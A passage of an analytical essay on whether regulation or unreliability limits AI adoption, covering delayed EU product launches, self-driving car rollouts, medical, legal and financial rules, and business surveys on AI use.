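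A fall of 9% is far too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot. If a company is worth 15 years of profits, losing all its profit for a month lowers its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have expected further restrictions, and Bertomeu and colleagues point out that the shares had not clearly recovered two months after ChatGPT came back. If investors did expect more restrictions, that would be evidence that fear of regulation lowers companies' value more than regulation does. But other news about these companies could also have moved their shares in those weeks, and data from one country in one month can't rule that out.

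*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a published article by the same team, is about financial analysts. During the suspension, analysts in Italy used AI less, issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts, and became less accurate. This is better evidence that losing ChatGPT affected work, because both groups covered the same companies and only the analysts in Italy lost access. Four months after its release, ChatGPT was already useful enough in this job that losing it had a noticeable effect.

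### How late products reached Europe

Delayed launches are more common than bans. The table lists some well-known cases and the law that the company or commentators blamed for each. One of them, Threads, is a social network rather than an AI product.

| Product | United States | European Union | Lag | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | Data protection |
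| Meta's Threads | 5 July 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 162 days | Mainly privacy rules |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, web app | 4 March 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 71 days | Unclear |
| Meta AI assistant, wide launch | 18 April 2024 | 20 March 2025 | 336 days | Data protection |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | 14 May 2024 | 26 March 2025 | 316 days | EU rules in general |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 days | AI Act |
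| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | 25 September 2024 | Withheld | – | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | Unclear |

The median lag for the seven AI products that eventually launched is 114 days. This probably overstates the typical lag, because famous delays are likely to be longer than most and the table leaves out every product that reached Europe on time. As Euronews (2025) suggests, privacy concerns probably also held up Threads. Its five-month delay shows that a company can run into these rules without offering a language model.

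*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a fuller count. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and withheld releases in the two markets to regulation. It attributes nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

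Data protection law was the main legal obstacle, particularly where companies trained on personal data, and it affected images, sound and video more than text. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so GovAI attributes the difference between the two places to stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, unclear rules caused part of the delay, and clearer guidance could have shortened it without weakening privacy. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't yet fine companies for breaking them.

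The delays also became rarer. GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Even before then, Europeans seldom lacked a good alternative. The EU had to wait for the top-ranked model on an index of capabilities only once, when the Claude 3 Opus web app was delayed by 71 days, and European developers could build on that model from the first day. A European business could almost always buy a language model close to the best available, so late launches can't explain much of Europe's slow adoption.

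GovAI's count has two important limitations. It counts each release once, so a small research model has as much weight as an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people. It also leaves out products that European companies abandoned because they feared the rules, since those products have no American launch date to compare against.

### Whether the companies' reasons can be believed

A company that dislikes a law can blame it for a delay that has another cause, so the best check is confirmation from a regulator. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Google and Meta for the whole EU, confirmed the company's account in two of the data protection cases. In June 2023 it said publicly that Google had not given it the documents it needed about Bard. A year later it asked Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta postponed its assistant.

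Regulation is a weaker explanation for the delay to OpenAI's voice mode. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) names the AI Act as the law cited in OpenAI's case, but none of the Act's bans applied until February 2025, more than three months after OpenAI launched the feature in the EU. The Act therefore didn't forbid the launch, though the company may have wanted time to check its future obligations.

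Apple's dispute with the European Commission is the hardest to judge. In June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said it would not ship it on iPhones and iPads in the EU. This was the second such delay for Apple's AI features (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*), and this time Apple gave no date. The company blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would give any rival assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that officials rejected a plan to phase in a safer solution over 18 months. The Commission said Apple simply asked for an 18-month exemption, and that "absolutely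 nothing" in the law stops it from launching new products.

Apple's launch plan helps narrow down the cause. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* says that Europeans will get Siri AI on Macs and Vision headsets. In 2025, Mac users in the EU could also use Apple Intelligence before iPhone users, as Lagercrantz, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, noted. The Commission has applied the Digital Markets Act to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not to the Mac's. If the obstacle were data protection law or unreliability in European languages, Apple would presumably have held Siri AI back on Macs too.

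The law therefore probably caused the delay, but Apple could have avoided it by launching the assistant and opening the same functions to rivals. It would then have lost an advantage over them and, if its warning is right, made its users less secure. The delay also gives Apple bargaining power if European customers blame Brussels. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who follows Apple closely, saw the delay as an attempt to pressure the Commission. In October Gurman expected the wait to last at least another five months.

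Kroet (2025), in *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*, reported that civil society groups think consumers lose nothing when companies hold back products that don't meet EU rules. These groups can accept that rules delay deployment and still disagree that the delay does any harm.

### Apple's wait in China

China requires approval before release, which has delayed Apple for much longer. American iPhones received Apple Intelligence in October 2024. In February 2025, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba confirmed that Apple had chosen it as a partner for the Chinese version. In June 2026, nearly 20 months after the American launch, the new Siri and Apple Intelligence features still had to go through local regulatory procedures (Стецюк, *Apple відклала запуск Siri AI для iPhone та iPad у ЄС*).

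Apple had a Chinese partner with approved models and a product that worked elsewhere, so unreliability probably doesn't explain the delay. Politics may have contributed, since the delay coincided with a trade war between the US and China. Chinese phone makers sold phones with approved AI assistants throughout this period. The rule held back one foreign company's product while hundreds of millions of Chinese people used similar tools, so the rule probably had little effect on total use.

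### Self-driving cars since 2015

Yudkowsky's example was a self-driving car that works but can't get approval. Self-driving cars have a longer record than language models, and the rules for them have varied widely between American states. If approval was the main obstacle, the cars should have appeared quickly wherever the law allowed them.

Driverless cars were slow to reach the public in Texas even though the law allowed them. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Texas did not prohibit such rides, and in 2017 it passed a law that expressly allowed driverless cars and stopped cities from regulating them. The public in Austin could not hail a driverless car until December 2022, when General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began a small service. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, followed in March 2025,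 more than nine years after Mahan's ride.

In August 2015 Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars and required no special permit. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. The state's main intervention in those five years came after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe in March 2018. The car's software had repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The governor suspended Uber's tests, but Waymo continued its own.

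In California, the need for a permit delayed Waymo's paid driverless service by eight months. Waymo was already giving free driverless rides in San Francisco when it applied in December 2022 to charge for them, and the state approved the application in August 2023 after postponing the vote. The city had objected because driverless cars had blocked fire engines and buses, so even this delay was partly a response to technical failures.

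Two months after the vote, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The regulator took Cruise off the road in California, but it would not have done so if the car had recognised that the woman was underneath it.

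### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He put the chance at 60%, which most of the people he had spoken to in the industry thought was much too high. He went on to make about a dozen similar bets. When the deadline came, only Phoenix clearly counted, and he conceded.

In his account of the loss, Christiano thought that both the technology and the rules had become mature enough for deployment, but that better technology would have made deployment significantly faster. He had underestimated the gap between a pretty good system and one that is good enough. He also warned against applying this lesson to every kind of AI, because driving, unlike programming, requires a long series of quick decisions that nobody can check first.

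He then estimated that reaching ten of the fifty largest American cities would take another two and a half years, until about January 2026. That forecast was close. By February 2026 Waymo had public riders in ten metropolitan areas, though riders in some of them still needed an invitation and one, Orlando, is not among the fifty largest cities.

### Where permission is now the obstacle

In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Baidu, its largest Chinese rival, had reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week the previous October. Tesla began a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car. Texas did not require this, so Tesla probably did it because it doubted its own software.

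Waymo's cars appear to be safer than human drivers. A study compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. Waymo's own staff did the study, though they relied on crash reports that companies must file with the government. The distance was too short to compare deaths, because American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 to 90 million miles. The cars still make mistakes that a careful person would not. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software in December.

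Technical limits still mattered where the law was permissive. Waymo did not take ordinary passengers on motorways in Phoenix until November 2025, ten years after Arizona opened its roads to self-driving cars. A company must also map each new city, buy cars and build depots, which takes time and money whatever the law allows.

Elsewhere, getting permission has become the obstacle. New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars from August 2025, with a specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed allowing driverless services in the rest of the state, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Washington, D.C., where Waymo had planned to open in 2026, still required a human driver at the start of that year. Amazon's Zoox began free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 but could not charge for them without a federal exemption, because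 its cars have no steering wheel or pedals.

China's government wants self-driving cars to spread, but it became more cautious after a crash in March 2025 killed three students in a Xiaomi car with assisted driving. That December it approved only two of nine carmakers' applications to sell cars that drive themselves on some roads, and it limited those cars to particular stretches of highway. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021 but still had no commercial robotaxi service at the end of 2025.

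Regulation has therefore come to account for more of the delay over time. Until about 2020, technical failure caused nearly all of it, since no company could offer a dependable public service even in states that would have allowed one. Waiting for permission then added several months in San Francisco. As Yudkowsky had predicted, the cars that Waymo already runs in Phoenix could not legally carry passengers without a driver in New York in early 2026.

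## Medicine, law and finance

In the US Census Bureau's business surveys, use of language models in finance and in professional services, the group that includes law firms, is above the average for all industries. If regulation were the main limit on use, the most heavily regulated occupations would use the models least, and these industry figures don't show that. But an industry average combines tasks that require a license with tasks that don't. In medicine, for example, prescribing a drug requires one but typing up a doctor's notes does not, so it is fairer to compare tasks within each field.

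Even this comparison has a weakness, because legislatures tend to require licences where mistakes do serious harm and clients can't easily spot them. An unreliable model would often be unsuitable for those tasks even if no licence were required. The most useful cases for separating the effects of regulation and unreliability are routine tasks that a model does well but the law reserves for people, and risky tasks that the law leaves open to anyone.

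### Medical devices and medical notes

In the United States, the FDA treats software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and its maker usually needs the agency's permission to sell it. A 2016 statute exempts software that advises health professionals, as long as it doesn't analyse images or signals and lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation. A company can therefore often avoid the approval process by leaving the decision to a doctor. In January 2026 the FDA said it would also not enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense.

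By the end of 2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI devices, most of them for reading medical images. The agency had not authorised any mental health devices built on generative AI when its advisers met to discuss them that November.

European law is stricter than American law about software that advises doctors. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs a certificate from an outside assessor, even if a doctor makes the decision. Prof. Valmed, a German tool that answers doctors' questions from medical guidelines, got its certificate in early 2025, and its maker described the certificate as the first for a language model. American doctors could already use a similar tool, OpenEvidence, without waiting for the FDA to clear it.

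Whether device law applies also depends on what a company says its product is for. In 2025 Gary Weissman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania showed that ordinary language models readily gave the kind of emergency advice that would make software a medical device, even when told to stay within the exemption from device rules. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. This use is risky but needs no licence, and it grew to that size despite the models' errors. The same month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, but did not offer it in the EU, Switzerland or Britain.

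Ambient scribes spread quickly in clinics. They record a consultation and draft a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. American companies can sell them without FDA authorisation because keeping records isn't diagnosis. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, 7,260 doctors used scribes in about 2.6 million consultations between October 2023 and December 2024. The group estimated that this saved 15,791 hours of paperwork, or about 22 seconds per consultation. Doctors also said they could pay more attention to patients, which may explain why they adopted scribes despite the small measured saving.

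England classified some of the same tools more strictly. In April 2025 NHS England said in guidance that a scribe that summarises a consultation, rather than only transcribing it, probably counts as a medical device. Two months later officials warned hospitals and surgeries about widespread use of products that didn't meet the rules, so the stricter classification evidently hadn't stopped people from using them.

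In the American Medical Association's survey, the share of doctors using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. When the association asked which regulatory step would most increase their trust in AI, 47% chose more oversight, so doctors weren't mainly asking for fewer rules.

### Therapy apps and prescription renewals

Several American states passed laws in 2025 restricting AI therapy. Illinois banned the use of AI to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It still let therapists use AI for administration. Nevada set penalties of up to $15,000. Utah allowed mental health chatbots if companies protected users' data and disclosed that the chatbots were machines.

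The Illinois law led at least one company to withdraw a product that people wanted. Slingshot AI blocked its therapy app, Ash, for users in the state and told them that the law had banned Ash while leaving general chatbots free to do harm. The company had an interest in saying this, but the complaint has some merit because people in Illinois could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT.

Woebot, an older therapy app with about 1.5 million users over its lifetime, closed in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Most of Woebot's replies were scripted. The company wanted to use language models, but Darcy said the FDA had not yet worked out how to regulate them. Woebot left the market after trying to follow the rules, while firms that called their products companions or assistants stayed.

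Some evidence suggests that such a product can help. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested a language-model therapist called Therabot on 210 adults. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, far more than in the comparison group. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, and staff monitored the conversations so they could step in. Stanford researchers found worse behaviour in products already on the market. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, one therapy bot gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge. The legislators could cite real failures, but their ban covered good systems as well as bad ones.

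Renewing a prescription is a better test because it is routine. The patient already takes the drug, and much of the work is checking for new symptoms and conflicting medicines. American law requires a licensed person to approve each renewal. In January 2026 Utah announced that it had waived this requirement for Doctronic, a company whose AI can renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. The patient pays $4. The list excludes addictive drugs, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

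Doctronic said its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure doesn't establish how safe the renewal service is, because those cases weren't renewals and doctors can also be wrong. Still, if a doctor must approve every renewal, that approval is most of the cost, so a better model saves almost nothing. Utah's waiver made the service possible without any improvement in the technology, which makes this one of the clearest cases for Yudkowsky's side in any of the three fields.

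### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes several copies of a language model act as a panel of doctors. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports the results. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The system also ordered fewer unnecessary tests.

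The cases were simulations built from written records. In the test, introduced in the 2025 paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the case and must ask for everything else, such as the patient's history, an examination or a blood test. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full record and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The score depends on the final diagnosis, and the researchers also add up the cost of the visits and tests. This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam, because asking the wrong questions can lead to the wrong answer.

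The human comparison was less demanding than it sounds. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams, and that the study compared the system with neither. The generalists worked alone. Letting them use reference material raised their score by 14 percentage points, so letting them consult a specialist might have raised it further. Much of the system's score came from the underlying models, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results, and the panel design added to it.

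Published puzzles are also an unrepresentative sample of patients, because cases are published only if the illness is interesting. For example, a rare disease might affect one patient in 1,000, and a system might recognise it 83% of the time but wrongly suggest it in 1% of other patients. Among 100,000 patients, it would find 83 of the 100 who had the disease and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, but they were also simulated.

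Microsoft still had to test the system on patients. The simulation "did not establish patient outcomes", according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), and the company has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Another team at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients at several points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model matched and often beat the doctors. But the hospital had already treated those patients, so nobody acted on the model's advice.

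The law would matter more after a trial with patients. A version that advised a doctor and showed its reasoning might fit the 2016 exemption, but one that directed emergency care probably would not, because the FDA generally treats software that gives time-critical advice as a device. A hospital would also have to connect the system to its records, where no gatekeeper supplies each finding on request. Fortune (2025) reported that when Microsoft presented an earlier version in 2025, its team said it needed both evidence from real clinics and suitable regulation.

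In late 2026, the main obstacle to using these systems for diagnosis was therefore the lack of evidence that they help real patients. Abolishing device approval would have let Microsoft sell MAI-DxO sooner, but a careful hospital would still have wanted the trial. If the trial goes well and hospitals then wait years for permission, regulation will become the main obstacle, as it did for self-driving cars in New York. Regulation was already the main obstacle to prescription renewals outside Utah and to therapy apps in Illinois and Nevada. Note-taking faced no comparable legal barrier in the United States, and its value depends mostly on how much correction the drafts need.

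### Selling legal advice and helping lawyers write it

American states forbid anyone without a law licence to practise law, which includes advising someone on their own case. Most states also forbid non-lawyers to own a share of a law firm, so a software company can't simply hire lawyers and sell their services. These rules matter most for people who can't afford a lawyer, many of whom would get no legal advice at all if they couldn't get it from a machine. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

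In early 2023 DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", planned to use an earpiece to feed its AI's arguments to a defendant in traffic court. Its founder, Joshua Browder, dropped the plan after, he said, state bar officials threatened him with prosecution. Yudkowsky's theory predicts this outcome, but nobody had shown that the use officials stopped would work. The Federal Trade Commission later found that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service was as good as a lawyer, and the company paid $193,000 to settle the commission's case.

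Two states relaxed their rules before ChatGPT existed. Utah began granting exemptions for new kinds of legal service in 2020, and Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021. Arizona had licensed more than 100 such businesses by early 2025, but many used outside money for ordinary work such as injury claims. The AI company Eudia obtained a licence for its own law firm there in 2025, but its customers are large companies rather than people without lawyers. If the ownership rules had been the main barrier to offering the public legal advice from AI, such advice should have become more common in Arizona. This is weak evidence, though, because a company that wants to advise people nationwide gains little from permission in one state.

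England makes a better comparison because its law reserves only a few activities for authorised professionals, such as conducting a court case or transferring property, and anyone may charge for general legal advice. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved the first law firm built around AI, Garfield, which helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 and charges £2 for a polite reminder letter. The client must approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible. The system may not propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of hallucinated cases too great.

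Companies that offer general chatbots avoid most of these rules by not presenting them as lawyers. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policy barred tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". After news reports that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, OpenAI said the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. People who represent themselves in court can use ChatGPT without breaking a licensing rule.

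Lawyers can also use any tool they like to prepare work, as long as they take responsibility for the work and protect their clients' secrets. In the American Bar Association's survey, the share using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, and by 2026 nearly all summer associates used it. Shulman had expected licence-holders to use AI in this way. When the association asked lawyers about their concerns, about 75% named accuracy. Firms that charge by the hour have another reason for caution, which no law imposes. If the model cuts a ten-hour job to four hours, the firm loses six hours of fees unless it changes its prices or finds more work.

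Licensing rules are the main obstacle to using language models to sell complete legal services directly to Americans. The rules protect people from bad advice, but they also leave many with no advice. For research and drafting inside law firms, the main obstacle is the time it takes to check the output. A tool that never invented cases would greatly reduce that time, but relaxing the licensing rules would not, because lawyers would still have the same duties to the client and the court.

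### What British banks told their regulator

Financial firms need permission to take deposits, sell insurance or advise on investments, but they can write software or summarise documents without it. British regulators added no special rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the existing duties that apply instead, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for customers, and the rules that make senior managers personally accountable. The most important for AI is a 2023 statement on model risk by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The PRA expects a bank to have each important model tested by staff who did not build it.

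In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was slowing the adoption of AI, one each for global banks, British-focused banks and insurers. According to its summary, published in February (Bank of England, 2026), firms at all three supported the Prudential Regulation Authority's framework, and several called the regulator's statement on model risk pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules.

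Firms blamed their own risk departments for more of the delay. These "second-line" teams, which check the decisions of the staff who run the business, were cautious enough to hold up projects, though participants disagreed about whether they were too cautious. Suggested reasons included a shortage of people who understood the technology and a desire to be able to prove compliance to supervisors. A framework that firms praised may therefore still have slowed them down, because they had to produce evidence that they had followed it.

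Model validators traditionally establish how a model turns its inputs into outputs. They can do this for a formula that scores loan applicants on a dozen variables, but nobody can fully do it for a language model. Several participants wanted to test and monitor results instead. If supervisors and risk teams accepted this, banks could use language models more widely without any improvement in the models. But the traditional approach fails only because language models are opaque, and a bank that stopped trying to understand a model would need much better evidence that it was reliable.

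Participants did complain about particular laws. Data protection law sometimes requires a formal impact assessment before a project starts, and several said this delayed deployment. Rules on where data must be stored could stop a bank from using one system in several countries, and differences between British, American and European rules added to compliance costs. Negotiations with AI suppliers were also slow because many suppliers didn't know what regulated firms must require of them.

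The firms' praise for the PRA is somewhat less credible because they were speaking to their own supervisor, with observers from the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, in the room. The summary doesn't name the speakers, but everyone at the meeting knew who they were. The complaints about data protection are more believable because another regulator enforces that law.

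*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports similar findings, with figures from a written survey. The Bank and the FCA asked firms how much various constraints limited their use of AI, and separated regulatory constraints from others.

| Constraint | Type | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy | Regulatory | 23% | 29% | 10% |
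| Resilience and cyber security rules | Regulatory | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| Consumer Duty and conduct rules | Regulatory | 5% | 21% | 23% |
| Shortage of skills | Other | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Safety, security and robustness | Other | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Transparency and explainability | Other | 16% | 38% | 25% |

A lack of skills and concerns about safety each constrained 81% of firms in the survey to some degree, while data protection constrained 62%. But firms called data protection a large constraint almost as often as skills, and more often than safety. The survey therefore supports the regulation hypothesis on data protection law, but gives much less support for it on financial regulation. The categories also overlap, since a bank may worry about explaining a model mainly because its supervisor will ask. Only 17% of the AI uses in the survey involved foundation models, the class that includes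 language models, so many answers probably concerned older techniques.

### Agents, trades and old data

By 2026 language models were much more common in British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on the next edition of the survey, published in October. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the regulators warned against comparing the figures directly because the respondents and scope had changed. Generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly for office productivity and coding.

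About 46% of the firms had agents that could act within fixed rules, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given an agent broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

Licensing doesn't explain this restraint very well. These firms are licensed to trade, and banks have let conventional algorithms place orders without human approval for decades, under rules that require testing and emergency stops. A language model is harder to test in advance, and one bad order can lose far more money than the model saves in traders' time. Firms therefore have both regulatory and financial reasons to keep a person in charge, and a bank would probably do so even without a regulator.

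American law requires lenders to give rejected loan applicants the specific reasons for the decision, and regulators have said that using a complex algorithm does not exempt them. A language model can always write a plausible reason, but the lender can't be sure it is the true one. A more accurate model would not solve that problem unless someone could also verify its explanations.

Models are even harder to understand when firms buy them from a supplier. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 24% of firms surveyed in 2026 had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built. The most common major constraints on buying AI were security and resilience (40%) and limited transparency (34%). More than half of firms found it difficult to apply their model-risk principles to a supplier's model.

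Some firms deployed systems without good controls. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, describes an October 2026 paper in which the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment. Risk departments therefore can't have been blocking every deployment.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the university's business school, looked beyond Britain in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The report covers 628 organisations: 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators and central banks. Asked about their main difficulties in adopting AI, 41% of firms named talent and 40% the quality and availability of data. Only 23% named the legal and regulatory environment, fewer than named technology, money or difficulty measuring results. Regulators named it more often,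 at 35%, when describing their own use of AI.

Old systems seem to explain part of this. Among traditional institutions, 49% named data as a difficulty, compared with 34% of fintechs (younger, technology-based firms). Vendors blamed their clients' data even more often. In the same report, staff of CGAP, a group that works on financial services for the poor, call data "the binding constraint to scaling AI". The same two problems, data and talent, ranked highest in the centre's 2020 survey, before most firms had heard of language models. A bank with customer records in three incompatible databases would struggle with any new software, so these answers suggest difficulty integrating software rather than hallucination.

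Some 70% of firms also counted hallucinations and unreliable outputs among the top risks of AI, but many of them used the models anyway. And 69% wanted clearer guidance from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with the contentment at the Bank's roundtables, though Britain's guidance may be clearer than most. Part of the data problem is also legal, since 41% of vendors said that privacy laws and other limits on sharing data hindered their clients.

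For coding, document work and other internal tasks in finance, the main obstacles were data and skills, followed by slow validation. Repealing the financial rules on AI would have sped up some of that validation but would not have changed the databases. Data protection law was the strongest legal constraint, especially for systems that cross borders. The cost of a mistake was enough to keep people in charge of trades and payments. Lenders must give true reasons for loan decisions, and that duty would still limit the use of a model even if it made fewer mistakes than a loan officer.

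## What firms say holds them back

Most American firms with no plans to use AI say it doesn't apply to their business. European firms that have considered AI but don't use it mainly mention a lack of expertise, and about half also mention unclear law. In one large survey of managers whose companies already used AI, regulation ranked first among the obstacles. These answers can all be true because the firms were at different stages of deciding whether and how to use AI.

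### American firms with no plans to use AI

The largest of these surveys is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million American employers outside farming. The bureau divides them into six panels and asks each panel to report every 12 weeks for a year, according to *Census Bureau Releases Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2024). In the winter of 2023–24, it added a supplement about AI. Firms that did not plan to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months could give several reasons why.

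*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that firms' most common reason for not using AI was that it was not applicable to their business. The national share giving this reason was 80.9%, and the study drew on about 164,500 responses. The Census Bureau repeated the supplement between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those it approached (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

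Results from two states show the less common answers. The New Hampshire figures come from Manchester Ink Link's *NH businesses lag when it comes to AI use, expectations*, and the North Carolina figures come from Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. Smith notes that North Carolina's results closely track the national ones.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | New Hampshire, 2023–24 | North Carolina, 2025–26 |
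|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 85.8% | About 63% |
| Technology not mature enough | 5.7% | Not given |
| Privacy or security | 5.0% | About 22% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 4.6% | About 22% |
| Too expensive | 2.5% | About 7% |
| Concerns about bias | 2.2% | Not given |
| Lack of skilled workers | 1.5% | About 6% |

Neither list includes an answer about law. The questionnaires may still have offered one, since the bureau withholds some estimates that it considers unreliable. Another 3.7% of the New Hampshire firms chose "other", which could include legal reasons. But if the 2023–24 questionnaire offered a legal answer, few firms in the state can have chosen it.

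The answer closest to unreliability, that the technology was not mature enough, was the second most common in New Hampshire, but fewer than 6% of firms chose it. These results therefore give little direct support to either regulation or unreliability as the explanation, and most of the firms had not got far enough to worry about either.

"Not applicable" is also hard to interpret. A roofer may mean that a chatbot can't lay tiles, which is a limit of the technology. An accountant may mean that nobody has shown them a profitable use for AI, and a clinic manager may believe the law forbids using it. Some managers may not know that their staff already use it. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, and some workers used it without their firm having formally adopted it.

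The share of firms choosing "not applicable" seems to have fallen between the two supplements, while privacy and lack of knowledge became more common answers. Part of the change is probably due to new wording. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI in producing goods or services, so a manager could reasonably leave out drafting emails. It then began to ask about AI in any business function, and almost every business has some correspondence or marketing that a language model could help with. The think tank EIG put national use at 17.3% under the new wording and found quite a large gap between the two measures in some industries.

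Fortune (2024) reported that around 14% of the firms using AI in the 2023–24 survey did not expect to go on using it. The bureau's researchers thought this might reflect experiments or temporary use. These firms should know more than most about the technology's faults, but only 5.4% of firms used AI at the time, so they made up less than 1% of all businesses. Two thirds of the firms that had never used AI did not expect to start.

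### Use by sector and size

Finance firms use AI more than the average firm despite their industry's many rules, while retailers use it less, even though a shop needs no licence to let a model write product descriptions. At the start of May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail and 19.8% across all firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*.

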